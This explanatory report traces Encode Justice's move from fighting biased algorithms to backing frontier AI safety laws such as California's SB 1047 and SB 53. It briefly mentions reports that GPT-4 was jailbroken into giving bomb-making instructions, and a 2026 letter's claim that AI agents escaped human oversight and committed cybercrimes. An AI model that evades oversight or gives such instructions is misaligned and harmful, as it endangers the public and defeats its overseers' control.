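Revanur explained the change most fully in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough", and that people would overestimate biased or unreliable systems and defer to them because it was efficient. She said she was now more afraid that society underestimates how capable AI will become and isn't preparing for it.

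She credited ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released during her first year of college. Friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to reason with her, at first with little effect. Once she was using large language models, the technology behind such chatbots, every day, she felt "humbled" by how dismissive she had been. Later in the same interview she gave more credit to deliberate reflection, saying she recognised catastrophic risk only by stepping back and asking whether she was fundamentally wrong about the world. Both explanations could be true if the chatbot prompted that reflection.

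Documents from 2023 and 2024 confirm that she had been a sceptic and that chatbots changed her outlook. But they indicate a different trigger for the change from the one she remembers, and they show that the group first warned publicly of catastrophe months later.

### What the old and new fears share

In 2020, Revanur worried that society would "gradually hand over the keys" to AI, beginning with decisions such as who stays in jail. She still worries about people handing decisions to machines. In both the earlier and current forms of her worry, people misjudge the machine and may find it hard to regain control of a decision once they've stopped making it themselves.

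The disagreement is over whether they overestimate or underestimate it. Replacing a court's poor risk score with an accurate one would address much of the 2020 fear. But improvement adds to the fear of highly capable AI, because people will trust a better system with more and may be less able to stop it if it does something they never intended. Evidence for one fear can also weaken the other. A chatbot that invents a court case confirms the fear of relying on bad software but makes it harder to believe that AI could soon escape human control.

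This is awkward for an advocate, who has to tell legislators both that AI is worse than its sellers claim and that it may soon be more powerful than anyone is ready for. But both claims can be true of different systems or at different times. For example, a judge can trust a simple checklist too much while Congress underestimates the models that companies will build in five years.

Revanur's earlier case against accurate facial recognition doesn't connect algorithmic justice to catastrophic risk, because it was about officials abusing a tool that worked, not about a system that its own developers can't control.

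### The youth letter and the White House roundtable

On May 1, 2023, Revanur led ten youth organisations in writing to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The signatories wanted more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards and better technical knowledge in government, according to Politico's profile *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, published the same day.

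Revanur told Politico, "We were somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI." She called the letter "a marking point that we're pivoting". These remarks support her later description of herself as a sceptic, and they are better evidence than the 2026 interview because she made them at the time.

In 2023, however, she explained the trigger differently. Politico reported that her "aha moment" came from reading a February *New York Times* article about a seductive and conniving chatbot, probably Kevin Roose's account of a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him. Her 2026 explanation was that she had used ChatGPT. She could easily have done both that winter, and regular use of ChatGPT may have made the article more alarming. She did not credit a theoretical argument about catastrophe in either account.

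The pivot in May was also narrower than the later change. Politico's reporter mentioned growing concern about chatbots that deceive and manipulate people, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most tasks, but he raised AGI in his own words and did not quote Revanur on it. Neither of the demands he described from the letter was specifically about catastrophic risk.

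The wider debate had already turned to catastrophic risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. At the end of May, executives of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone working on AI policy that spring would have come across the subject.

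On July 12, Revanur attended a roundtable with Vice President Kamala Harris (dated by Gaynor's *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*). The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists ten guests. Most led consumer, labour or civil rights organisations, including the AFL-CIO union federation and AARP, which represents older Americans. Their examples were AI-enabled scams against seniors, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks.

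Administration officials spoke of "current and potential risks", but the examples the White House listed were all present harms and did not include a loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The White House did not attribute the examples to particular guests, so Revanur may have raised something else. The meeting shows that the administration grouped Encode Justice that summer with organizations defending consumers, workers and minorities.

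In September, TIME's profile *Sneha Revanur* came closer to the story she told in 2026. She described friends using ChatGPT to write to professors and to end relationships. But she used this to argue that her generation deserved a say in regulation, and she compared AI to social media, which lawmakers had been slow to regulate even after its harms were well documented. She didn't mention catastrophe there either.

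### The first warning of lost control

Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wrote to eight members of Congress in a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which the Institute dates to October 25, 2023. They warned that if AI surpasses people at most tasks, "we may struggle to control it altogether, with potentially existential consequences", and wrote of "the specter of catastrophic AI".

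This is the earliest dated public text in which Encode Justice clearly named both loss of control and catastrophe, unless the May letter went further than Politico reported. The group also mentioned "potential catastrophic risk" in the undated website text it wrote after the July roundtable. Catastrophic risk therefore most likely entered its public agenda in the second half of 2023, at least several months after Revanur started using ChatGPT.

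Encode Justice wrote the letter with the Future of Life Institute, which had been warning about extreme risks for years, so some of the language may have come from the institute. But the passage on "catastrophic AI" is explicitly about Encode Justice, which described itself as a movement of nearly 900 young people that refused either to "bury our heads in the sand" or to abandon its "unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms".

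The evidence in the letter was weaker than its warning. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute cited early reports that users could "jailbreak" GPT-4, or trick it past its safety rules, to get bomb-making instructions, and reports that drug-discovery software could design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. A weapon designed on a computer still has to be made and delivered before it can hurt anyone. Both examples also involve people misusing AI, and neither shows that AI could escape human control. The two groups relied on a conditional claim about systems that did not yet exist to support that part of the warning.

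The main demand was a federal licensing system, similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. To get a license to deploy an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Independent evaluators would check for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny, but licensing would also cover high-risk uses of narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task.

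This built on the AI agency that Revanur and Rotenberg had suggested in 2022, though the model was now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration instead of the Food and Drug Administration. Much of the regulatory approach was familiar to the group, but it was now meant to prevent a much larger kind of harm.

In January 2024 Revanur made the case on her own in Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She repeated the examples of bomb-making instructions and chemical weapons. She said it had become apparent "over the last year" that AI carried unanticipated risks of catastrophic harm, and that people could lose "meaningful human control" of it. She said groups like hers were "shifting" to prepare for those threats without losing sight of existing problems.

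That timing agrees with her memory of a change that began in her first year of college, but the reasons she gave had changed. In 2026 she recalled being persuaded by an experience rather than arguments, while in 2024 she gave the public conventional arguments, with reported examples and a prediction about more powerful systems. She may have thought that others would be convinced by different things than she was, and neither account rules out other influences, such as funding.

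### What AI 2030 asked for

Encode Justice set out its combined agenda in *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. The plan's five authors were all 22 or younger. The plan listed 22 goals for governments and companies under five calls to action.

The table counts the goals by the harms they are meant to prevent. The last column counts goals that address discrimination or privacy as well as dangers from the most powerful models.

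| Call to action | Goals | Present harms | Catastrophic risks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protect rights and freedoms | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure our economic future | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban fully autonomous weapons | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate for safety | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **17** | **2** | **3** |

The 17 goals on present harms include labels for AI-generated content, limits on deepfakes, public assessments of systems that affect people's rights, and research on bias. These goals clearly reflect Encode Justice's earlier work. Revanur and colleagues cited wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and warned that even unbiased software could do harm if police used it to repeat existing patterns of overpolicing.

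The economic goals are the hardest to classify. Revanur and colleagues counted job displacement among the harms "already with us", but they suggested a universal basic income in case future conditions called for a more dramatic response. They also warned, in a goal about research funding, that maximising AI's capabilities could lead to "human disempowerment". Moving these two goals to the last column would leave 15 that address only present harms.

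The two goals that deal only with catastrophic risk are both about war. One is a treaty against offensive weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and the other is investment in AI for peacekeeping. They count as catastrophic here because the concerns behind them included mass casualties, though also smaller accidents and attacks on the wrong targets.

The three goals closest to the group's later work on frontier models each combine both kinds of concern:

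- A global authority would limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale computing hardware. It would also protect privacy.
- An international research institute, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, would study fairness as well as alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- National rules would track the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They would require tests of the most advanced systems and make negligent developers liable. Governments would also apply existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection.

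AI 2030 does not include the licensing system from the October letter. Its proposed national rules would require developers to test the most advanced models, but not to get permission before releasing them. Other language carried over almost unchanged. In both documents, Encode Justice claimed a moral imperative to confront current risks and "future-proof for oncoming ones".

Counting goals can make the agenda look more weighted towards present harms than it was. A label on a chatbot's output is a much smaller request than a global authority with the power to enforce safety standards. A list also shows what a group supports but not how it spends its time, though in an interview that Encode reposted, Revanur called the agenda "in many ways, a to-do list for us by 2030".

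The signatories came from both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who warn about losing control of advanced systems, signed the plan. So did Margaret Mitchell, whom Revanur had quoted in 2022, and Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had attended the Harris roundtable. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, told the South China Morning Post that the plan's focus on "inclusivity and safety" had attracted her (*Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*).

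### The "false choice" argument

Such a broad list assumed that present and future dangers belonged on the same agenda. In their October letter, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute said that choosing between today's documented harms and tomorrow's potentially catastrophic threats was a "false choice". Harris had used the same phrase at the July roundtable about the choice between innovation and protecting Americans. On a podcast in February 2024, Revanur discussed an "illusory divide" between AI ethics and AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024).

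The argument begins with harms already happening, such as algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses, at least some of which were well documented.

It then adds that more powerful AI could do much greater damage, and that governments should act before it does. The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as it is plausible and severe enough to justify preparation, as with a pandemic.

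The last step is the claim that AI governance is "not zero-sum". If a single law can reduce both kinds of danger, a legislator loses nothing by pursuing both. The proposed licensing system was meant to reduce both by letting evaluators test a model for discrimination and for help with weapons before its release.

Critics doubted this last step most. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, and a hearing on extinction may take the place of one on hiring software. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the May 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's article *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. He said that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today".

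Civil-society groups put similar pressure on the government, often in milder terms. In Human Rights Watch's *US Congress Must Regulate Artificial Intelligence to Protect Rights* (2023), published eight days before the October letter, a group of organisations urged lawmakers to centre the debate on AI's current effects. In November, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than 15 allies thanked Harris for putting present harms ahead of "industry-led talking points". The following March, the ACLU and others asked the federal AI Safety Institute not to let emerging concerns overshadow known harms, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024).

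Okezue Bell, another youth leader, headed Fidutam, a group that said it had more than 1,500 members and consulted the Future of Life Institute about AGI. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, he told the Senate, as Encode Justice had, that it faced a "false choice" between near-term and long-term risks. But he still thought the two causes competed for money. He complained that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, were concentrating on existential risks, which he thought took support away from groups fighting algorithmic injustice. Bell gave no figures, so his statement doesn't show how much money moved or whether donors would otherwise have given it to those groups.

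One reply is that work on present harms helps with future ones. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Bell similarly expected work on biased policing and mass surveillance to support the development of AI that serves human interests. This is plausible for measures such as independent audits and developer liability, which could deter several kinds of carelessness. But it doesn't apply to everything on the AI 2030 list. For example, monitoring computer chips does little for tenants rejected by an algorithm, and labeling political advertisements doesn't help prevent the creation of biological weapons.

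Another reply is that total attention can grow. Revanur told Drollette that an "absolute explosion of interest" in AI over the previous year had brought her group its visibility. If alarm about powerful models makes more legislators willing to learn about AI, they may also be more willing to hear from advocates for people harmed by hiring software. But the growth doesn't help everyone equally, and time is still limited, both for members of Congress and for a small advocacy group whose members are in school.

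Encode Justice could also answer, correctly, that limited resources don't force anyone to work on only one problem. But this doesn't fully meet the objection. Most of the civil-society letters were about how much attention each kind of risk should get, and their signatories could agree that both deserve some while arguing that present harms should come first.

The argument also depends on how broad the law is. The licensing system in the October letter would have covered high-risk uses of narrow AI, potentially including the pretrial scores that Encode Justice began by opposing. SB 1047, the California bill that the group co-sponsored in 2024, would not have covered those scores because it was limited to the largest models.

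## Frontier AI bills become the main work

Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder Wiener bill that the group co-sponsored under its shorter name, Encode. Encode has since backed similar laws in New York and Illinois and tried to stop Congress from overriding the three states' laws.

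### What a California co-sponsor does

In Congress, a cosponsor is a member who signs on to a colleague's bill. In California, the word can also mean an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps its author, the legislator who introduces it, to draft and negotiate it. The author has the final say over what to accept. Cosponsors have no vote, but they can be in the room while lawmakers and lobbyists argue over the wording. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that organisations usually can't do this in other states.

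For SB 1047, she said, Encode won over labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Since SB 53 passed, the group has also tried to influence how the state enforces the law, because an office without enough experts or money can't do much with the safety plans that companies publish.

Encode's part in these bills is easier to confirm than its part in the city surveillance ordinances because co-sponsors are on the record. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), a statement by co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, names Encode among the leaders of a "multi-year campaign" for AI safety in the state. The Secure AI Project was the third co-sponsor of SB 53. The lead legislative staffer on the bill has since joined Encode, which suggests that Encode and the legislative staff worked closely together.

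### The vetoed bill and the signed one

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it internally if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

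Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but thought it focused too much on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones and systems used in risky settings, according to CoinGeek's *Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law in California*. Encode Justice began by fighting one such system, the pretrial risk score. But the law Newsom signed a year later also focuses on the biggest developers, so that focus can't have been his whole objection.

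After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of researchers to recommend what the state should do. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 and said he was closely monitoring the group's work. After the group published its final report in June, Wiener's office amended the bill to match the report more closely, and the legislature passed it in September.

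According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, SB 53 is meant to prevent incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
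|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes one and publishes a redacted copy | Large developer writes, publishes and follows one |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No such duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who work on serious risks |
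| Internal deployment | Within the ban on unreasonably risky use | Large developer sends the state summaries of its risk assessments |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in who decides how much safety is enough. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued if it didn't. Under SB 53, the developer must publish its plan for dealing with such risks and follow it, so a company with a weak plan can still comply.

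### What Encode gave up and what it kept

Revanur most regretted losing the audits. She said outside auditing had been "very central to the bill originally" and that the co-sponsors had to negotiate it away.

The provision she was proudest of concerns internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. A law that applied only at release would miss models a company kept to itself. This was a practical concern by 2026. The policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, said Anthropic had its Mythos model in internal use about a month before the US government knew of it.

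Revanur said industry lobbyists wanted internal deployment taken out of SB 53, and that it stayed in primarily because Encode negotiated hard. The provision is in the law, but the credit to Encode rests on her own account of private talks. She also described the provision loosely, as a secure channel through which lab employees can warn the state about internal models. In the statute, the confidential channel for internal risks is for the companies' own summaries, and separate sections protect employees who report dangers. The provision Encode and its allies defended is also weaker than the one in SB 1047, which would have covered internal use more strictly.

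Encode didn't emphasise either issue when Wiener announced his main amendments on July 9, 2025. In its press release, Encode (2025) highlighted published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also stressed that the bill would write into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

Revanur later described this as a deliberate method, in which advocates find something a few companies already do and push to require it of the whole industry. Companies can hardly call such a rule impossible to follow. But she acknowledged that the rule changes little at companies that were already keeping their promises. It matters more for a company that would otherwise have dropped a promise when a competitor got ahead.

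### Did SB 1047 prepare the ground?

Several other factors could explain SB 53 without giving Encode much of a role. By 2025 legislators were more worried about AI, partly because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The governor's experts had recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener had left out much of what companies had fought in SB 1047. The resulting bill was mild enough that KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

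Revanur accepted much of this when her interviewer put it to her. She said SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory" and that the working group's recommendations became the bill's "core bones". But she argued that the campaign for SB 1047 was partly responsible for the easier conditions of 2025. That campaign got the bill through the legislature, introduced lawmakers to the idea of regulating frontier models, and built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also got the attention of Newsom, who convened the working group whose report shaped SB 53.

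The order of events supports her claim about the working group, since Newsom convened it in response to the bill he had just vetoed. SB 1047 therefore did lay groundwork, but Encode's share of that is harder to judge, because Wiener and the other co-sponsors worked on the same bill and Elon Musk posted about it.

Later in the interview, Revanur was less positive about SB 1047. She said advocates can make things worse by being too aggressive too soon, and that there was "some story" in which the bill had done some of that. Both accounts may be right, since a bill can bring an issue to a governor's attention and also unite an industry against it. No one knows whether a milder bill could have passed in 2024 without a veto first.

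SB 53 was also hard to pass. Some of the largest companies put millions into a last-minute campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Some of that money may have been meant to fight the laws that would follow SB 53 elsewhere.

### The dispute with OpenAI

While Encode was working on SB 53, it was in a dispute with OpenAI over the company's structure. Musk had sued OpenAI and asked a federal court to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Encode asked to support that request as an amicus curiae, an outside party that offers the court an argument. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) has a court stamp of December 27, 2024, although Encode (2024) announced it as filed "today" on December 29 and Revanur later placed it in early 2025. Encode argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to put its charitable mission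 first, while directors of the planned company would have to balance public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. It cited the 2023 statement on extinction, but added that the court didn't need to accept that risk to see a public interest in safe AI, because people already faced algorithmic bias and disinformation.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53, then accused OpenAI on October 10 of using the Musk lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI had asked about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported Calvin's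 reply that Musk didn't fund the group and had never spoken to it. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had also demanded all documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding for its defence against Musk. That plausibly explains the questions about Musk, since Encode had supported part of his case, but it is much less clear why OpenAI needed an advocacy group's communications about a state bill. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas.

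Revanur was more conciliatory. She said publicly that OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should meet, but that its concerns about collusion were reasonable and it "wants to be a force for good". She later explained that Encode would keep running into OpenAI's lobbyists in state capitals and wanted to be able to work with them. Encode had just three full-time employees at the time, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin's posts got about 6 million views by Revanur's count, and she saw the subpoena as proof that Encode was "playing in the big leagues". OpenAI took the group seriously enough to seek its records, and a senior executive answered Calvin in public. By May 2026 OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill with outside audits, which it had opposed in California. Revanur thought pressure from OpenAI's own employees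 was one likely reason, and she did not claim credit for Encode.

### New York, Illinois and the case for state laws

The Illinois bill, SB 315, included the audits that California had dropped. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded on May 26 and 28, Revanur said the legislature had passed the bill the day before.

Under SB 315, auditors check only whether a developer is following its own safety plan. If a company promises to run one quick test for whether its model can help with cyberattacks, and runs it, the auditor can report that it kept its promise. According to Transformer, a draft federal bill released in June would also have auditors judge whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risk and recommend changes.

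New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53 and also relies on transparency. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Encode says on its staff page that its co-executive director Adam Billen helped "advance" the act, and Revanur has said the group helped pass it. But neither the staff page nor her interview describes what Encode did in Albany, such as which clauses it worked on or which legislators it persuaded. There is even less detail about Illinois. Revanur said only that the California law had made Encode's job easier there. Encode evidently worked on both bills, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

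These laws require fairly little of companies, and Revanur's case for them doesn't depend on their immediate effects. She hopes California and New York will build offices with staff who understand frontier models and receive information from the companies. If AI advances quickly and Congress does nothing, those states could act sooner than a government without such an office.

She also values the laws as bargaining power, because once states have rules, supporters of those rules can refuse any federal law that offers less. Without SB 53, she argued, Congress might have concluded that AI safety had no political support and passed a weak or voluntary framework.

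One risk of this approach is that a modest state law could become the model everyone else copies, and companies could then say that regulators have already dealt with the problem. Revanur pointed to Illinois as evidence that standards can keep rising. The June federal draft also supports her view, since it included transparency rules similar to those in California and New York and tougher audits than Illinois required.

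The argument about emergencies is weaker. Revanur herself said states often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker security for sensitive information from AI companies. A state office may also learn a lot from companies' safety plans, but it would still need the legal power and technical staff to intervene if a model were out of control.

### Nuclear weapons in the defence act

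Encode also says it helped to pass a federal restriction on AI in nuclear weapons systems, which Congress included in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Encode listed the first AI safeguards for those weapons among its "landmark victories in Congress", and on its staff page it credits Billen and his co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi.

This would be the group's clearest legislative success on catastrophic risk in Washington, and it fits the concern about military AI in AI 2030. But the evidence for Encode's role comes from Encode itself, and it hasn't said in either place whether it wrote the language, found a sponsor in Congress or joined an existing effort.

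The provision doesn't seem to have settled the matter either. In June 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which she would have had little reason to do if the earlier act had already ruled that out.

### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could undo the state laws through preemption, in which a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

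Encode called itself "instrumental" in rallying the opposition and said it had led five open letters in a month and a half, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 concerned parents. That claim is more specific than most in its record, and a campaign of that size could well have helped make the moratorium unpopular. The vote can't show how much it helped, because the margin was 98. Nearly every senator had given up on the moratorium by the end, including many whom Encode's letters are unlikely to have persuaded.

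Supporters of preemption tried other routes. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

#### Parents, performers and conservatives

The people who opposed these efforts had little else in common. Revanur described conservatives worried about families, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and singers and actors who didn't want software to copy their voices. She said Billen held monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies, and she shared the credit with other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

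The coalition's members wanted different state laws, but all of them would lose if Congress blocked the states, so they could oppose preemption together without agreeing on what a good AI law would contain. Agreement is harder when a partner asks for support on its own bill. Revanur said Calvin checks child-safety bills for threats to free speech before Encode backs them.

The technology industry mainly argues that companies can't comply with 50 sets of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He expected small businesses to suffer most. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would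 save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Most of that argument doesn't apply to the laws Encode helped with. These laws cover only frontier model developers, few of which are small businesses, and have similar transparency rules. But Encode also wants each state to be free to go further than the last, so the differences between state laws would grow if its strategy worked.

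#### A federal bill that split safety advocates

In late May 2026, Revanur said the other side had failed to produce any framework that could draw away part of the coalition. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft with the tougher audits. It would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Revanur had asked for a well-resourced centre and for rules stronger than those in Illinois, and the draft partly met both requests.

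In return, states could not have regulated AI model development for three years. Transformer reported that safety advocates were divided over this trade. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought it worthwhile because the government urgently needed to start building its own capacity, and waiting for a better bill would delay that. Opponents objected that states could no longer strengthen their frontier laws, while Congress had yet to pass any. The draft might also have blocked some state bills on child safety, in which case Encode's partners would have lost something they cared about even if the audits were excellent.

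Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. By September, Trahan's office was saying that the act would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Encode, wrote to Senate leaders with three main demands for a federal law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory audits by independent evaluators, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The third demand would rule out a three-year freeze on state rules, even if the federal audits were good.

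The signatories said it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They cited a series of incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents, and said models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Encode Justice had no such examples when it warned about lost control in October 2023. The new incidents are better evidence that companies can lose control of their models, though they were much less serious than the disasters the laws are meant to prevent.

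The list of signatories also supports Revanur's description of a broad coalition. It includes the conservative Institute for Family Studies alongside Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. The Tech Oversight Project, which had praised Vice President Harris in 2023 for putting present harms first, also signed.

By autumn, public opinion was moving in their favour. The super PAC Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, had spent $8.2 million opposing the congressional campaign of Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. He lost, but the winner endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, thought the summer's incidents and the backlash to them had made it untenable to support preemption without an equivalent federal standard. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses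 of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

On November 19, Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor, so states could keep laws that protected people more than the federal one, as Encode and the other signatories had asked. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out that the change leaves a difficult question about who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, one state might require more frequent audits while Congress requires more thorough ones.

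The idea behind SB 53 is still spreading. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He opposes broad federal preemption of state laws and told a panel in Washington on December 1 that three years is "a lifetime in AI". But he would have states deal mainly with matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

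## From student chapters to a paid policy staff

In late 2021 Encode Justice had an executive team of 12 high-school students and three college students. By July 2026 Encode listed ten people on its staff page, including two lawyers and a former aide in the California legislature.

| Date | Stated size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15, plus Revanur | Teenage volunteers in the Proposition 25 campaign, according to Metz |
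| Late 2021 | 250 | Members, according to Metz and Mic |
| Mid-October 2023 | Over 600 | High-school and college members, according to InfluenceWatch |
| October 25, 2023 | Nearly 900 | Young people in the movement, according to its joint letter to Congress |
| 2024 | Nearly 1,000, in more than 50 chapters | High-school and college students, according to Encode Justice |
| October 2025 | 3 | Full-time employees, according to Goldman |
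| July 2026 | 10 | People on the staff page |

The membership figures all come from the group, even those that others published. InfluenceWatch took "over 600" from the group's website in mid-October 2023, and less than two weeks later the group told Congress it had nearly 900 members. It is unlikely to have grown by half in that time, so one number was probably out of date or counted different people. In June 2024, EFF put the total at over 1,000, but its description of the group closely followed the Encode Justice website.

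It is also unclear what made someone a member. In North Carolina, a student joined by filling out an online form. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people did regular work. If each of the 1,000 students belonged to one of the 50 chapters, the average chapter had about 20 members.

### What a chapter did

Encode Justice invited students on its website to start a chapter or join one nearby. A chapter could cover a campus, a state or a country. The group called its chapters "autonomous", but also had people overseeing them.

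One of those people, a student named Kashyap, was still in high school. In *Kashyap*, an undated Boston University interview, he said he joined after facial recognition software misidentified him at school. He led the Illinois chapter, then became global chapter director, responsible for more than 40 chapters. He might talk to the Korean chapter one morning and to students in Egypt or India the next, using Zoom and Slack. He also lobbied congressional offices in person in Washington.

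The best account of a chapter's work comes from EFF's June 2024 interview with Siri M., who led the North Carolina chapter. Its members were high-school and college students, mostly from around Research Triangle Park. They lobbied the council of Cary, a town near Raleigh, to adopt the ACLU's model bill on police surveillance. Before lobbying, they won support from a local computer-security conference, the racial-justice group Emancipate NC, and the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups that EFF supports. Siri did not say that Cary had adopted the bill.

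The chapter also lobbied the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data privacy. Its members ran a workshop on AI in policing and collected students' accounts of surveillance at school. They wrote a memo on technology policy in North Carolina for legislators and the press, as part of an Encode Justice project across the states.

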